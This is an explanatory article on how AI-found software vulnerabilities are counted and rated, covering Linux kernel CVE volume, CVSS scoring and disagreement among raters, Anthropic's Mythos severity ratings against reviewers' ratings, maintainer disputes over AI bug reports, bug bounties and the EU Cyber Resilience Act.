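The number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel version is also rising. Versions in the 6.x series fixed about 500 on average. Version 7.0 passed 1,000, version 7.2 reached 1,500, and by 1 September the count was approaching 2,000, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026). TechSpot (2026) attributes the rise to bugs found by AI. The kernel developers count much as they did before, so this is probably a real increase in fixes, as Mozilla's April figure is for the same reason.

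### Can anyone find the important ones?

In July the Linux kernel team published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. Meissner (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, quotes a complaint from Peter Gutmann, another subscriber to the public open-source security mailing list oss-security. Gutmann asked whether this was "malicious compliance", meaning following the CVE rules so literally that the records become useless.

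The CVE Program's advice to assign an ID in doubtful cases partly justifies the team's assignments, but it is a weaker justification when a fix has no security impact. Sultan Alsawaf, who works on the kernel at the Linux company CIQ, used a series of Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July. *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) lists a CVE for a false warning when a virtual machine shuts down and another for incorrect performance statistics.

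The models sorted the CVEs in stages for about $192, with cheaper models dismissing the easy cases. They set aside 214 CVEs after reading the descriptions, 204 more after reading the fixes, and 36 after studying in detail whether an attacker could exploit them. For the remaining 27, the model tried to disprove each finding. Nine ended up on the list of serious flaws. All nine affect only particular set-ups, such as servers that run strangers' virtual machines on certain AMD processors, and none was an emergency for Linux users in general.

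This suggests that a company can handle the large number of CVEs, but the results need to be treated with care. Alsawaf found that later stages corrected real mistakes by earlier ones, and doesn't recommend relying on a single pass. Some of the reasons for dismissing flaws are also weak. One flaw that might let an attacker gain control of a host machine was dismissed on the grounds that the kernel developers had already fixed it. But they assign CVE IDs to fixes, so this is true of practically every CVE on the list, and a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it.

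Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw from the spring, is a better test of the policy because it turned out to matter. It was in the code that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions, and someone with an unprivileged account on a machine could use it to gain greater privileges. The kernel team had fixed it and given it an ID before the researchers who found it published the details at the end of April. The way the researchers disclosed it still "left vendors, projects, and users scrambling", according to LWN's *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*.

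Greg KH found this confusing, since Copy Fail was "one of the few CVE ids that we have provided a score for". In *CVE-2026-31431*, Solar Designer (2026) checked whether a Linux distribution could have used the score as a warning. On Saturday 25 April, about four days before the news broke, the kernel team had added scores to 168 CVEs. The scores ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, and Copy Fail got 7.8. Solar Designer concluded that "by the score alone, this one really does not stand out".

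The written reasons for the score weren't much help either. They describe a possible way round encryption checks, corrupted data and crashes, but leave out the fact that made Copy Fail urgent, that an ordinary user could gain greater powers over the machine.

Both sides can cite this case. If the people scoring the flaw didn't recognise its main danger, a team that gave IDs only to obviously serious bugs might not have given it one, which is the kernel developers' argument for giving IDs to almost every bug. But having an ID did not get the flaw fixed in time on many systems, because distributors had no practical way to pick it out.

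The kernel team sometimes knows that a flaw is about to become widely known. Solar Designer proposes that the team privately warn distributors in such cases, about a week before the details come out. The proposal doesn't involve assigning fewer IDs. The researchers could have given a warning too, although the kernel team and the distributors' private mailing list have conflicting rules that make this difficult. Distributors would learn from the warning that the flaw was about to become widely known, which they can't learn from an ID or a score of 7.8.

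Without one, the safest course is to install every stable kernel update. Solar Designer suspects this may be the kernel team's real message. Firefox's rollups lead to much the same advice, since nobody can choose among 154 bugs that share a record. The advice is easier to follow for users of a browser that updates itself than for a company that maintains an older kernel and has to copy each fix into it.

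### The same hundred fixes

The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. A project's own staff find and fix 100 independently fixable bugs. Of these, 40 have a clear security impact, 50 might have one, and 10 have none. The bugs fall into three groups according to which supported versions contain them.

| Practice | CVE IDs |
|---|---|
| No IDs for bugs that staff find, as at some browser makers | 0 |
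| One rollup for each group of versions, as at Mozilla | 3 |
| One ID for each bug with a clear security impact | 40 |
| One ID for each fix that might matter, as in the Linux kernel | 90 |
| Mozilla's practice if outsiders had reported the same bugs | 90 |

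## Who rates severity, and how ratings change under review

Many public totals include only serious vulnerabilities. In May 2026 Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand "high- or critical-severity" vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) also counts only high and critical CVEs. Notable organisations published about 1,500 of them in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release.

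To be included in a count of serious vulnerabilities, a flaw must be labeled a vulnerability and rated "high" or "critical". If a reviewer lowers the rating to "medium", the flaw is no longer counted, even though the flaw itself hasn't changed.

Anthropic's dashboard has fields for three severity ratings per finding. Claude gives the first before any outside review, an outside security firm gives the second, and the third comes from the maintainer, usually through a published advisory.

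### How CVSS turns answers into a score

A CVSS score comes from a short questionnaire. In version 3.1, which many raters still use, four questions are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to do something. Three more are about the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, called *scope*, is whether the harm spreads beyond the security boundary of the faulty component.

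Each answer has a fixed weight. If the harm doesn't spread, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the weights like this:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

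Take a flaw that Mythos found in MinIO, a system for storing files across a cluster of machines. An attacker can use it to read files outside the storage area. The attack works over a network (weight 0.85), is simple (0.77) and needs no action by a user (0.85). It can leak a lot of data (0.56) but can't change anything or stop the service (both 0), so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The rest depends on the privileges the attacker needs:

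| Privileges required | Weight | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) |
| Low | 0.62 | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) |
| High | 0.27 | 1.23 | 4.9 (medium) |

The attacker needs the cluster's root token, which gives broad control over the storage system, so the last row applies. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-42600* lists the same score, 4.9. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* works through a different flaw whose answers match the first row. A rater who overlooked the token would include the MinIO flaw in the headline count.

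The official record uses the newer CVSS 4.0, which replaces scope with separate questions about harm to other systems. CVE Program's *MinIO* (2026) gives the flaw a 6.9, two points higher than its CVSS 3.1 score and 0.1 below the threshold for a high rating.

### The May review

Separately from its partners, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and rated 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

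The first percentage is the share of findings that describe a real flaw, and the second is the share that would stay in a count of serious vulnerabilities. The difference is 493 real flaws that the reviewers rated medium or lower, about three times the 165 findings they rejected as invalid. In total, more than one in three findings dropped out of the headline count, compared with the roughly one in ten that a reader would expect from the 90.6% alone.

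The reviewers examined only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so they could remove findings from that group but not add any. If the model had wrongly rated a dangerous flaw medium, they would not have caught the error.

Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed. This assumes that the 1,752 reviewed findings resemble the rest. If the firms received the most promising findings first, the estimate is too high.

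### One critical rating in eight

Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, looked at the 27 Mythos findings that had public CVE IDs by 22 May. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports how the model's ratings compared with those of the maintainers and independent scorers:

| Severity | Mythos | Maintainers and independent scorers |
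|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the model's 27 severity ratings changed under review. Thirteen had been too high, and one, for a flaw in the command-line data-processing tool jq, had been too low. Only one of the eight critical ratings held, which would have reduced the count of critical flaws to one. The combined count of high and critical flaws would have fallen less, from 23 to 17.

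With only eight ratings, one success is statistically compatible with a true rate of anything up to about half, and flaws that become public early may not be typical. Echo also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*, Echo argues in its report that companies' main problem is now judging and fixing flaws rather than finding them. The individual cases are more informative than the percentage because anyone can look up the facts that changed a rating.

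Temporal Server runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows and separates different users' workflows into *namespaces*. Mythos found that a user of one namespace could tamper with or delete workflows in another, and rated the flaw critical. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the dashboard's page for the finding, lists the model's rating but has no entry from a firm or the maintainer. Mythos had found the flaw by reading code, and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the software.

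Temporal's developers gave the flaw a low severity score of 2.3. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an attacker has to know or guess the victim's workflow IDs. The server also has to be configured so that its internal components can act across namespaces, for instance by running a service called internal-frontend. The model's report mentions that service and its excessive powers, but not that installations without such a configuration are safe.

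Help Net Security makes the attack sound harder than it is by writing that the attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential. According to the CVE description, the credential belongs to Temporal's own worker process, and the bug lets an ordinary user with write access misuse it. Temporal's hosted cloud service was also vulnerable if the attacker and victim shared the same part of it.

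Temporal's score of 2.3 may be too low, even though the critical rating was too high. Temporal rated the impact on integrity and availability as low, but a customer whose workflows had been deleted by a stranger might rate it higher. Temporal is also the CNA for its own product, and NVD had not added a score, so Temporal's was the only one listed.

This may not be a downgrade. The CVE record came out on 1 April, but Anthropic's page lists 8 May as the date the report went to the maintainer. If both dates are right, Temporal set its score before it received the report.

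Vulners' copy of Anthropic's page shows that Claude rated the MinIO flaw critical, the firm rated it high and the maintainer rated it medium. Most of the gap comes from the root token, since anyone who holds it can already do a lot of damage.

The way people install MinIO is a reason to rate the flaw higher. According to the advisory, as reproduced by GitLab, an attacker can read any file on the host, including its password file, if MinIO runs as the machine's root user. The official Docker image long ran MinIO as root by default. The token is a good reason not to call the flaw critical, but the potential harm to an administrator with an old default installation is greater than "medium" suggests.

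Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) now shows that the company withdrew its report on 19 August without giving a reason. The MinIO advisory still stands, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the flaw didn't exist.

Users can adjust a CVSS score for their own installation, but the published score is normally unadjusted, so someone has to choose one typical installation to base it on.

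### The dashboard's larger comparison

By 2 November, Anthropic could compare Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and 88% matched. Of the 302 findings Claude had rated critical, the firms agreed on 170 (56%) and lowered another 110 by just one level, to high. Of the 1,430 Claude had rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in those two categories.

In May the equivalent figure for real flaws was 69%. The models may have become much better at rating severity since then, but the November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with priority given to critical and high ones, so it is less likely to include findings that a firm cut to low. The firms also see the existing rating when they reassess a finding, which may pull their own rating towards it.

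Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower, the same direction of error as in Echo's small sample. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see when it rates a finding. Those rules are much like the threat models used to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability.

The dashboard's November list shows "low" for the Temporal flaw, in line with the maintainer, and "medium" for the jq flaw. The list gives one rating per flaw, with no indication of who assigned it, so it can't be used to confirm that the model had underrated the jq flaw.

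### Do people agree any better?

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four flaws from a set of eight. They chose common types of flaw and focused on three questions that experienced raters had said cause arguments.

When a flaw required a victim to open a malformed document in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% of participants called the attack local and 40% called it a network attack. CISA and SUSE split in the same way over the crafted file that crashed readelf. Participants also divided roughly 60 to 40 on scope, whichever flaw they were rating. One wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." If the MinIO flaw had required low privileges, changing scope alone would have raised its version 3.1 score from 6.5 (medium) to 7.7 (high).

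Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% changed their severity rating for at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 moved to a different severity band. Two of the four flaws in this retest were minor shortcomings that some people wouldn't score at all, but the share is nearly the same without them (25 of 59).

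Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people scored vulnerabilities. Consulting the official documents while rating did help, but about 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector because it produced the low score that felt right.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the study probably overstates disagreement on everyday flaws, but other comparisons also find a lot of it. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 384 participants by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from NVD's.

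NIST also compares its own answers with those of individual CNAs. Its answers matched 77.2% of those from Talos, Cisco's security research group, in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 01/03/2026* (2026), and 68.8% of VulDB's in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 05/05/2026* (2026). For one flaw, VulDB rated all three kinds of harm low, while NIST rated all three high, explaining that the description listed "no limiting factors". Under the formula, VulDB's answers give a score of 5.3 (medium) and NIST's give 7.8 (high).

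NIST's analyst assumed the worst about facts missing from the material, as the model seems to have done with Temporal and MinIO. By contrast, the participants who changed their ratings in the retest were inconsistent without leaning either way. Of their 51 changes, 27 went up and 24 went down. Taking the median of several people's ratings would reduce that kind of error, but asking a model several times won't help if it lacks the same fact each time.

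Such comparisons will also become rarer, because NIST no longer routinely adds a second score to a CNA's.

### One question at a time

At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. According to the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026), models may do better if they judge each CVSS component separately against a definition, but the notes include no data on this. Other participants reported growing distrust of AI-produced CVSS scores.

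The method should help with scores that a model guesses. It can't supply missing facts, so a model that doesn't know about MinIO's token could still answer "none" to the question about privileges. But a reviewer who knows MinIO could spot the wrong answer, correct it and recalculate the score, which is much easier than disputing the single word "critical". The missing facts have to come from the project. Another speaker at the forum, Jessy Ayala, described a tool under development that judges a report's severity using the project's own security policy. A person then checks the result.

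The curl developers refuse to publish CVSS scores because several CVSS questions depend on how a program uses curl, which the team doesn't know. They instead rate each flaw with a single word, from low to critical, which rightly looks less precise than a number. NVD or CISA can still add a score to a record that lacks one, and a company whose software sorts flaws by CVSS score will then rank curl's flaws by the score NVD or CISA assigned.

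## What each party gains or loses from the label

The people who label a flaw a "vulnerability" seldom do the work that follows, and some of them profit from the label. Similarly, if NVD scores a curl flaw too high, the extra work falls to the companies that hurry to patch it.

That gives several parties a reason to prefer one label over another, but it doesn't prove they acted for that reason. The record shows what people reported, paid for and refused, but their motives are mostly a guess unless they explained them.

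### Finders with something to sell

AI developers and security firms gain publicity from vulnerability counts. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI bug-hunting agent built by its DeepMind and Project Zero teams, had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source projects (PiunikaWeb, 2025). OSS-Fuzz, Google's free automated testing service, has found tens of thousands of "bugs" since 2016, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). Few readers would take that to mean tens of thousands of ways for an attacker to get in, so the choice between "bug" and "vulnerability" matters to anyone selling a model.

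Finders sometimes choose the lesser label, though. AISLE chose it for 160 of the problems it sent curl, and Anthropic publishes how often outside reviewers lower its model's ratings. Both practices shrink the headline figure but make the remaining claims easier to believe, which may also help the finder's business, especially when maintainers publish their verdicts.

An inflated label doesn't prove that somebody wanted publicity, because a model without information about a project's threat model can overrate a finding by mistake. OSS Scanner sent curl its 36 ordinary bugs in an automated email to people who were certain to check them, so publicity was an unlikely motive.

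### FFmpeg and a game from 1995

The video library FFmpeg can decode Smush, a format LucasArts used in its games. In 2025 Big Sleep reported a memory error in that decoder. FFmpeg's developers, nearly all volunteers, fixed it. On 30 October their X account described the patch as fixing an issue with the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995.

Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, collects the posts in which the FFmpeg account used that phrase and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix what it found. Roberts, in *AI vulnerability reporting fails maintainers*, quotes a more specific demand from 3 November: "The core of the debate is Google should send patches."

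Google had stated its position before the dispute began. Under Project Zero's standing policy, which accompanies each report, the recipient has 90 days to get a fix to users (Google Project Zero, 2019). If it does, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it becomes public at the deadline. In July 2025, Google announced a trial in which it would also disclose, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had made the report (Willis, 2025). The notice names the project and product but leaves out the technical details.

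Willis justified the early notice by saying that a fix in a library doesn't protect anyone until the companies that use the library pass it on and people install the update. The notice tells those companies that something is coming. This is a fair reason for the notice, but it doesn't answer the complaint about patches. Google also applies the same 90-day deadline to everyone, including Apple, which can pay people to meet it. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, has many entries for Apple.

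The report gave the developers something to fix, so it wasn't "slop" in the usual sense of machine-written junk. The age of *Rebel Assault II* doesn't settle whether the bug was a vulnerability, because an attacker doesn't need anyone to play the game. If a website lets FFmpeg open whatever visitors upload, a stranger can send it a newly made Smush file. A site that had switched off old formats would be safe from this bug.

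FFmpeg had the stronger argument about who should do the work, because Chrome and YouTube both use the library and Google had the staff to write a fix. Robert Graham, a security researcher whom Roberts quotes, thought the volunteers were "justifiably upset" but defended the reports, because he expected attackers to learn the same AI techniques within six months to a year. A deadline can protect users from attackers and still be unreasonable to impose on a volunteer.

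Google has since begun sending patches through a different programme, OSS-Fuzz. In July 2026 OSS-Fuzz began passing certain crashes to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a fix. Kilian and Ingram say that Google tests each patch, has an engineer review it during the trial period, and sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. The service covers memory errors that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ code, so it wouldn't automatically apply to Big Sleep's reports.

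This was not necessarily a concession to FFmpeg. Kilian and Ingram don't mention the dispute, and Google had already unveiled CodeMender in October 2025, the month the argument broke out. Google's list still used the same 90-day deadline in November 2026.

FFmpeg was friendlier to Anthropic. After Mythos, also an AI model, found the H.264 flaw, the FFmpeg account wrote, "there are real patches they sent", according to MalwareTips' *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic's Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*. One post is weak evidence, but it fits what the developers had said all along, that they minded the unpaid work more than the source of the report.

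### libxml2 stops keeping secrets

Maintainers were complaining about the work of handling security reports before AI tools produced most of them. Apple, Google and Microsoft all use libxml2, a library for reading XML files. By 2025 its only maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was an unpaid volunteer spending several hours a week on security reports.

*Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes an incident that may have finally prompted the policy. On 7 May, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies filed three security reports, including one about a crash that might let an attacker deny service. The researcher asked Wellnhofer for a CVE ID and an expected patch date, but didn't include a patch. Wellnhofer couldn't assign an ID because neither libxml2 nor GNOME, the project that hosts it, was a CNA. He had already fixed about 100 similar bugs and didn't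 think that kind of bug was critical to security.

The next day he announced that he would treat security issues like any other bug, making them public on arrival and fixing them when he had time.

Brockmeier thinks the company would get "another notch in their CVE belts" and Wellnhofer would get extra work. The extra work is well documented, but Brockmeier is inferring why the company looks for bugs. The report shows only that the company's researcher wanted an ID and a date.

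Wellnhofer accepted that libxml2 had vulnerabilities, although his policy looks like the verdict "just a bug". He refused the duties that usually come with the vulnerability label. The project's readme, as quoted by OSnews, called the library "full of security bugs" and said it was foolish to use it on untrusted data.

The most demanding of those duties is the *embargo*, a period in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until a fix is ready. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that keeping the secret takes work and can delay the patch. Like the Linux developers, Bachmeyer doubts that secrecy helps much with AI-found flaws. Bachmeyer was replying to a message that urged maintainers to filter reports with AI agents and keep them private. The message came from a company's sales address, and the sender had an obvious interest in promoting AI filtering.

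There is still an argument for embargoes, however. Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME contributor, worried that attackers would exploit libxml2 flaws that were public but not fixed. A volunteer who fixes bugs "when there is time" can leave a public flaw unfixed for months. Wellnhofer answered that the companies relying on libxml2 should help maintain it or stop using it.

Wellnhofer stepped down as libxml2's maintainer in September 2025. His resignation notice, reproduced in Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Maintainer Steps Down*, gives no reason. Some accounts, including *The CVE stigma*, an essay by the open-source developer oscerd, connect his departure to security reports. The connection is plausible, because when he gave up a related library, libxslt, in May, he blamed security researchers "breathing down the necks of volunteers."

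The libxml2 project then posted a notice that it was unmaintained and had known security issues, according to Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*. Companies that had been getting free fixes now had to find somebody else to write them.

### What bounties pay for

Individual researchers can earn money as well as credit from the label through a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay for vulnerability reports. A crash usually earns nothing if it is judged "just a bug", so a researcher with a borderline case has a good reason to argue that it is a vulnerability.

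Bounties can also pay for maintenance. In *Stepping down*, Wellnhofer (2021) thanked Google for bounties and other rewards that had funded his work on libxml2. This was the first time he left the project, and he did so because that income was running out. He returned the following January after a donation from Google.

curl shows what can happen when the payments stop. Oscerd cites Stenberg's estimates from when curl still had a bounty: about 20% of security reports were AI-generated noise, and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. On those figures, roughly three quarters were neither, so AI wasn't responsible for most of the reports that failed.

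Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026, hoping to discourage junk without losing the best reporters. In April he wrote, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* adds that the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen above its 2024 level. The number of reports also rose, so money can't have been the only reason people sent them.

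Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement. AI models were also getting better over the same months, and curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub and back.

For most of 2026 curl no longer paid for vulnerability reports, yet people kept sending it ordinary bugs labelled as vulnerabilities. They may have wanted a CVE ID to their name, and they may also have believed the model's assessment.

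Other programmes changed their terms in 2026:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund, stopped taking new submissions. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for helping to fix them. HackerOne, which announced the pause, said that balance needed to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.
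- GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept that shows a concrete security impact. If a report falls into a category that GitHub has already ruled out, the rejection may damage the sender's reputation score on HackerOne.
- HackerOne added "agentic validation capabilities" to help its customers check large numbers of AI-generated findings. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, also warned against dismissing such reports outright, since their quality had recently risen, as Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* notes.

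Google changed its terms three times. In March it began asking for stronger proof in its bounty program for open-source software, complaining that reports included invented attack paths and bugs with little security impact. The headline of CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) overstates the Google statement quoted in the article, which is about the quality of the proof.

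Google then revised its Chrome and Android bounties. It now prefers short reports that contain little more than a *reproducer* (a file or program that triggers the bug), according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Some individual payments fell, but SecurityWeek reports that Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

In early October Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes this to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed the reviewers. Only part of the programme closed, as Rudra (2026) makes clear in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, although some headlines implied that all of it had. The pause runs to the end of the year,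 according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*.

In *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, Keverenge (2026) enjoys the irony, since Google had spent much of the year praising AI bug hunting. The two cases differ somewhat because FFmpeg was complaining about a real bug, whereas Google says many of the reports it received were invalid.

These new requirements address different problems. A reproducer filters out false positives, because a nonexistent bug can't cause a crash. It is much less effective against ordinary bugs labeled as vulnerabilities, because those can cause crashes too. GitHub's requirement to show security impact addresses both problems, but it puts a greater burden on honest researchers, who may have found a dangerous memory error but lack the time or skill to build an attack.

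Slower reviews also drive away researchers the programmes want to keep. Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher quoted by Help Net Security, said he could not see himself continuing to send high-quality work to certain programmes that treat him like a newcomer.

### The people who receive the reports

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's July 2026 online forum on AI-enabled discovery, and hundreds took part in live polls. According to the CVE Program's notes, the audience leaned heavily towards people who process reports, with 49% working on receiving and validating them and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE IDs. When participants chose one main role, the largest group (31%) evaluated reports, assigned IDs or coordinated disclosure, while 17% managed vulnerabilities for an organisation and another 17% worked in policy, governance, risk or research.

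Many participants strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload. Maintainers and consumers of vulnerability data emphasised the extra work, and open-source maintainers in particular tended to say that automation had done little to reduce their manual effort. Researchers were generally more positive about automation. This roughly fits each group's incentives, since AI helps researchers produce reports that the others have to check.

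In written comments, some people described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. They also complained of "more bug reports framed as vulnerabilities" and of findings that ignored a product's threat model. Several noted that obvious junk was disappearing and that wrong reports now looked professional, which makes them slower to reject. A smaller group had noticed no meaningful change.

The poll's percentages don't reliably represent the whole industry, because participants chose to attend, and people struggling with AI reports are more likely to register for a forum about them. The organisers themselves called the polling a beta test. The comments don't show how common mislabelled bugs are, but they do show that the complaint extends beyond a few outspoken maintainers such as Stenberg. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) had reported similar complaints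 from maintainers in March.

Much of the behaviour of CNAs and vulnerability databases suggests that they don't welcome the volume, even though a bigger catalogue could make them look more important. At the forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues, incomplete technical information and flaws in abandoned projects with nobody to confirm them. NIST responded to the surge in records by scoring fewer of them. The Linux kernel team defends its position at the top of the CVE rankings, but it says it assigns so many IDs out of caution.

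A security firm that is also a CNA, such as AISLE, has a clearer conflict of interest because it can advertise a total that includes CVE IDs it issued itself. No public evidence shows that AISLE has lowered its standard as a result.

### Vendors and the Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor that admits to a vulnerability can worry its customers. Oscerd describes how one high-severity CVE can set off automated alerts at thousands of organisations, followed by more support requests than a volunteer can handle. Oscerd also reports having seen maintainers play down severity scores and deny that a bug was exploitable "when it clearly is". This is one developer's testimony and names no projects, so it shows that underlabelling happens but not how often.

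In the European Union the label can also have legal consequences. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products sold there. It defines three kinds of vulnerability, each narrower than the last, and attaches different duties to them:

| Term | Meaning | What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit | Fix it without delay, in proportion to the risk, and disclose it once an update is out | 11 December 2027 |
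| Exploitable vulnerability | A vulnerability that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions" | Not put a product on the market with a known one | 11 December 2027 |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | A vulnerability with "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission | Report it to the authorities and inform affected users | 11 September 2026 |

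Manufacturers have had to meet the reporting duties in the last row since September, including for products they were already selling. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

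The manufacturer is the first to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability, whether anybody could exploit it in practice, and whether the evidence of an attack is reliable. A regulator can disagree later. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but as adopted its penalty rules don't apply until December 2027.

Neither a CVE ID nor a finding from an AI model triggers the 24-hour reporting deadline in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A researcher's demonstration of an attack on a test machine isn't exploitation by a malicious actor, and under the Act's introductory text, flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. A vendor can therefore agree that an AI-found crash is a vulnerability without having to report it to ENISA.

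Once somebody does attack, a vendor is tempted to doubt the evidence. From December 2027 it will also have a reason to argue that a known flaw is not exploitable in practice, because otherwise it can't put the product on the market. The phrase "practical operational conditions" leaves room for this argument. Maintainers already ask a similar question, whether input reaches the code in normal use, but a vendor's product launch may now depend on the answer.

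Manufacturers have an incentive to underlabel, but so far there is no well-documented public case of one doing so because of the Act. Evidence would be slow to appear, because the reporting duties are less than three months old and the reports go to authorities instead of into a public catalogue. Fines may also discourage underlabelling, since a vendor caught hiding an attack will be worse off than one that reports a doubtful case.

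The Act also bears on the FFmpeg dispute. From December 2027, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, must tell whoever maintains the component. If it has written a fix, it must share the code. Volunteers who don't supply their software commercially are largely outside the Act, so these duties fall on the companies that build products from their work. But the duties don't arise if a company decides that the flaw is just a bug.

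### Users pay for both mistakes

If a project files a vulnerability as an ordinary bug, it can leave users exposed, particularly those who stay on an old version and install only security fixes. When a project labels an ordinary bug a vulnerability, users test and install an update that doesn't make them safer, and more urgent work may have to wait.

How much the label matters depends on how hard it is to update the software. At the forum, Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, said that engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. He favours AI-written fixes and frequent releases. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human, though people still reviewed them.

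A company that can install every update has little reason to care what anyone calls a bug. A hospital that has to test each update on its equipment can't do that, so it depends much more on someone else choosing the right label. Robert Hansen of the security firm Rude Evidence told the forum that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use. The hospital would do better to start with the flaws attackers are known to use and then check which of the others an outsider could reach on its machines.

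## How to read a public count of AI-found vulnerabilities

In November 2026, people writing about Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software quoted five of the company's totals: 37,966; 6,009; 5,087; 629; and 217. The totals differ because Anthropic counts suspected flaws, confirmed flaws, reports and fixes separately. Much of the argument about its results comes from comparing totals of different things.

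The same few steps help with any such total:

1. Find the unit, which may be a crash, a report, a bug, a fix or a CVE ID.
2. Find out who confirmed each item. It may have been the model, an outside reviewer, the maintainer or nobody.
3. Check which findings the reviewers looked at, and who chose them.
4. See whether duplicates count, and in which figure.
5. Work out what "found by AI" covers, since it can mean a model working alone or a researcher who used one.
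6. Look for the number of fixes.

### Anthropic's totals on 2 November

Anthropic's dashboard covers a year of findings by its Claude models:

| Stage | Number | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside firm checked |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Checked candidates that the firm judged real |
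| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reported findings that drew a reply |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings that maintainers have since fixed, as far as Anthropic knows |
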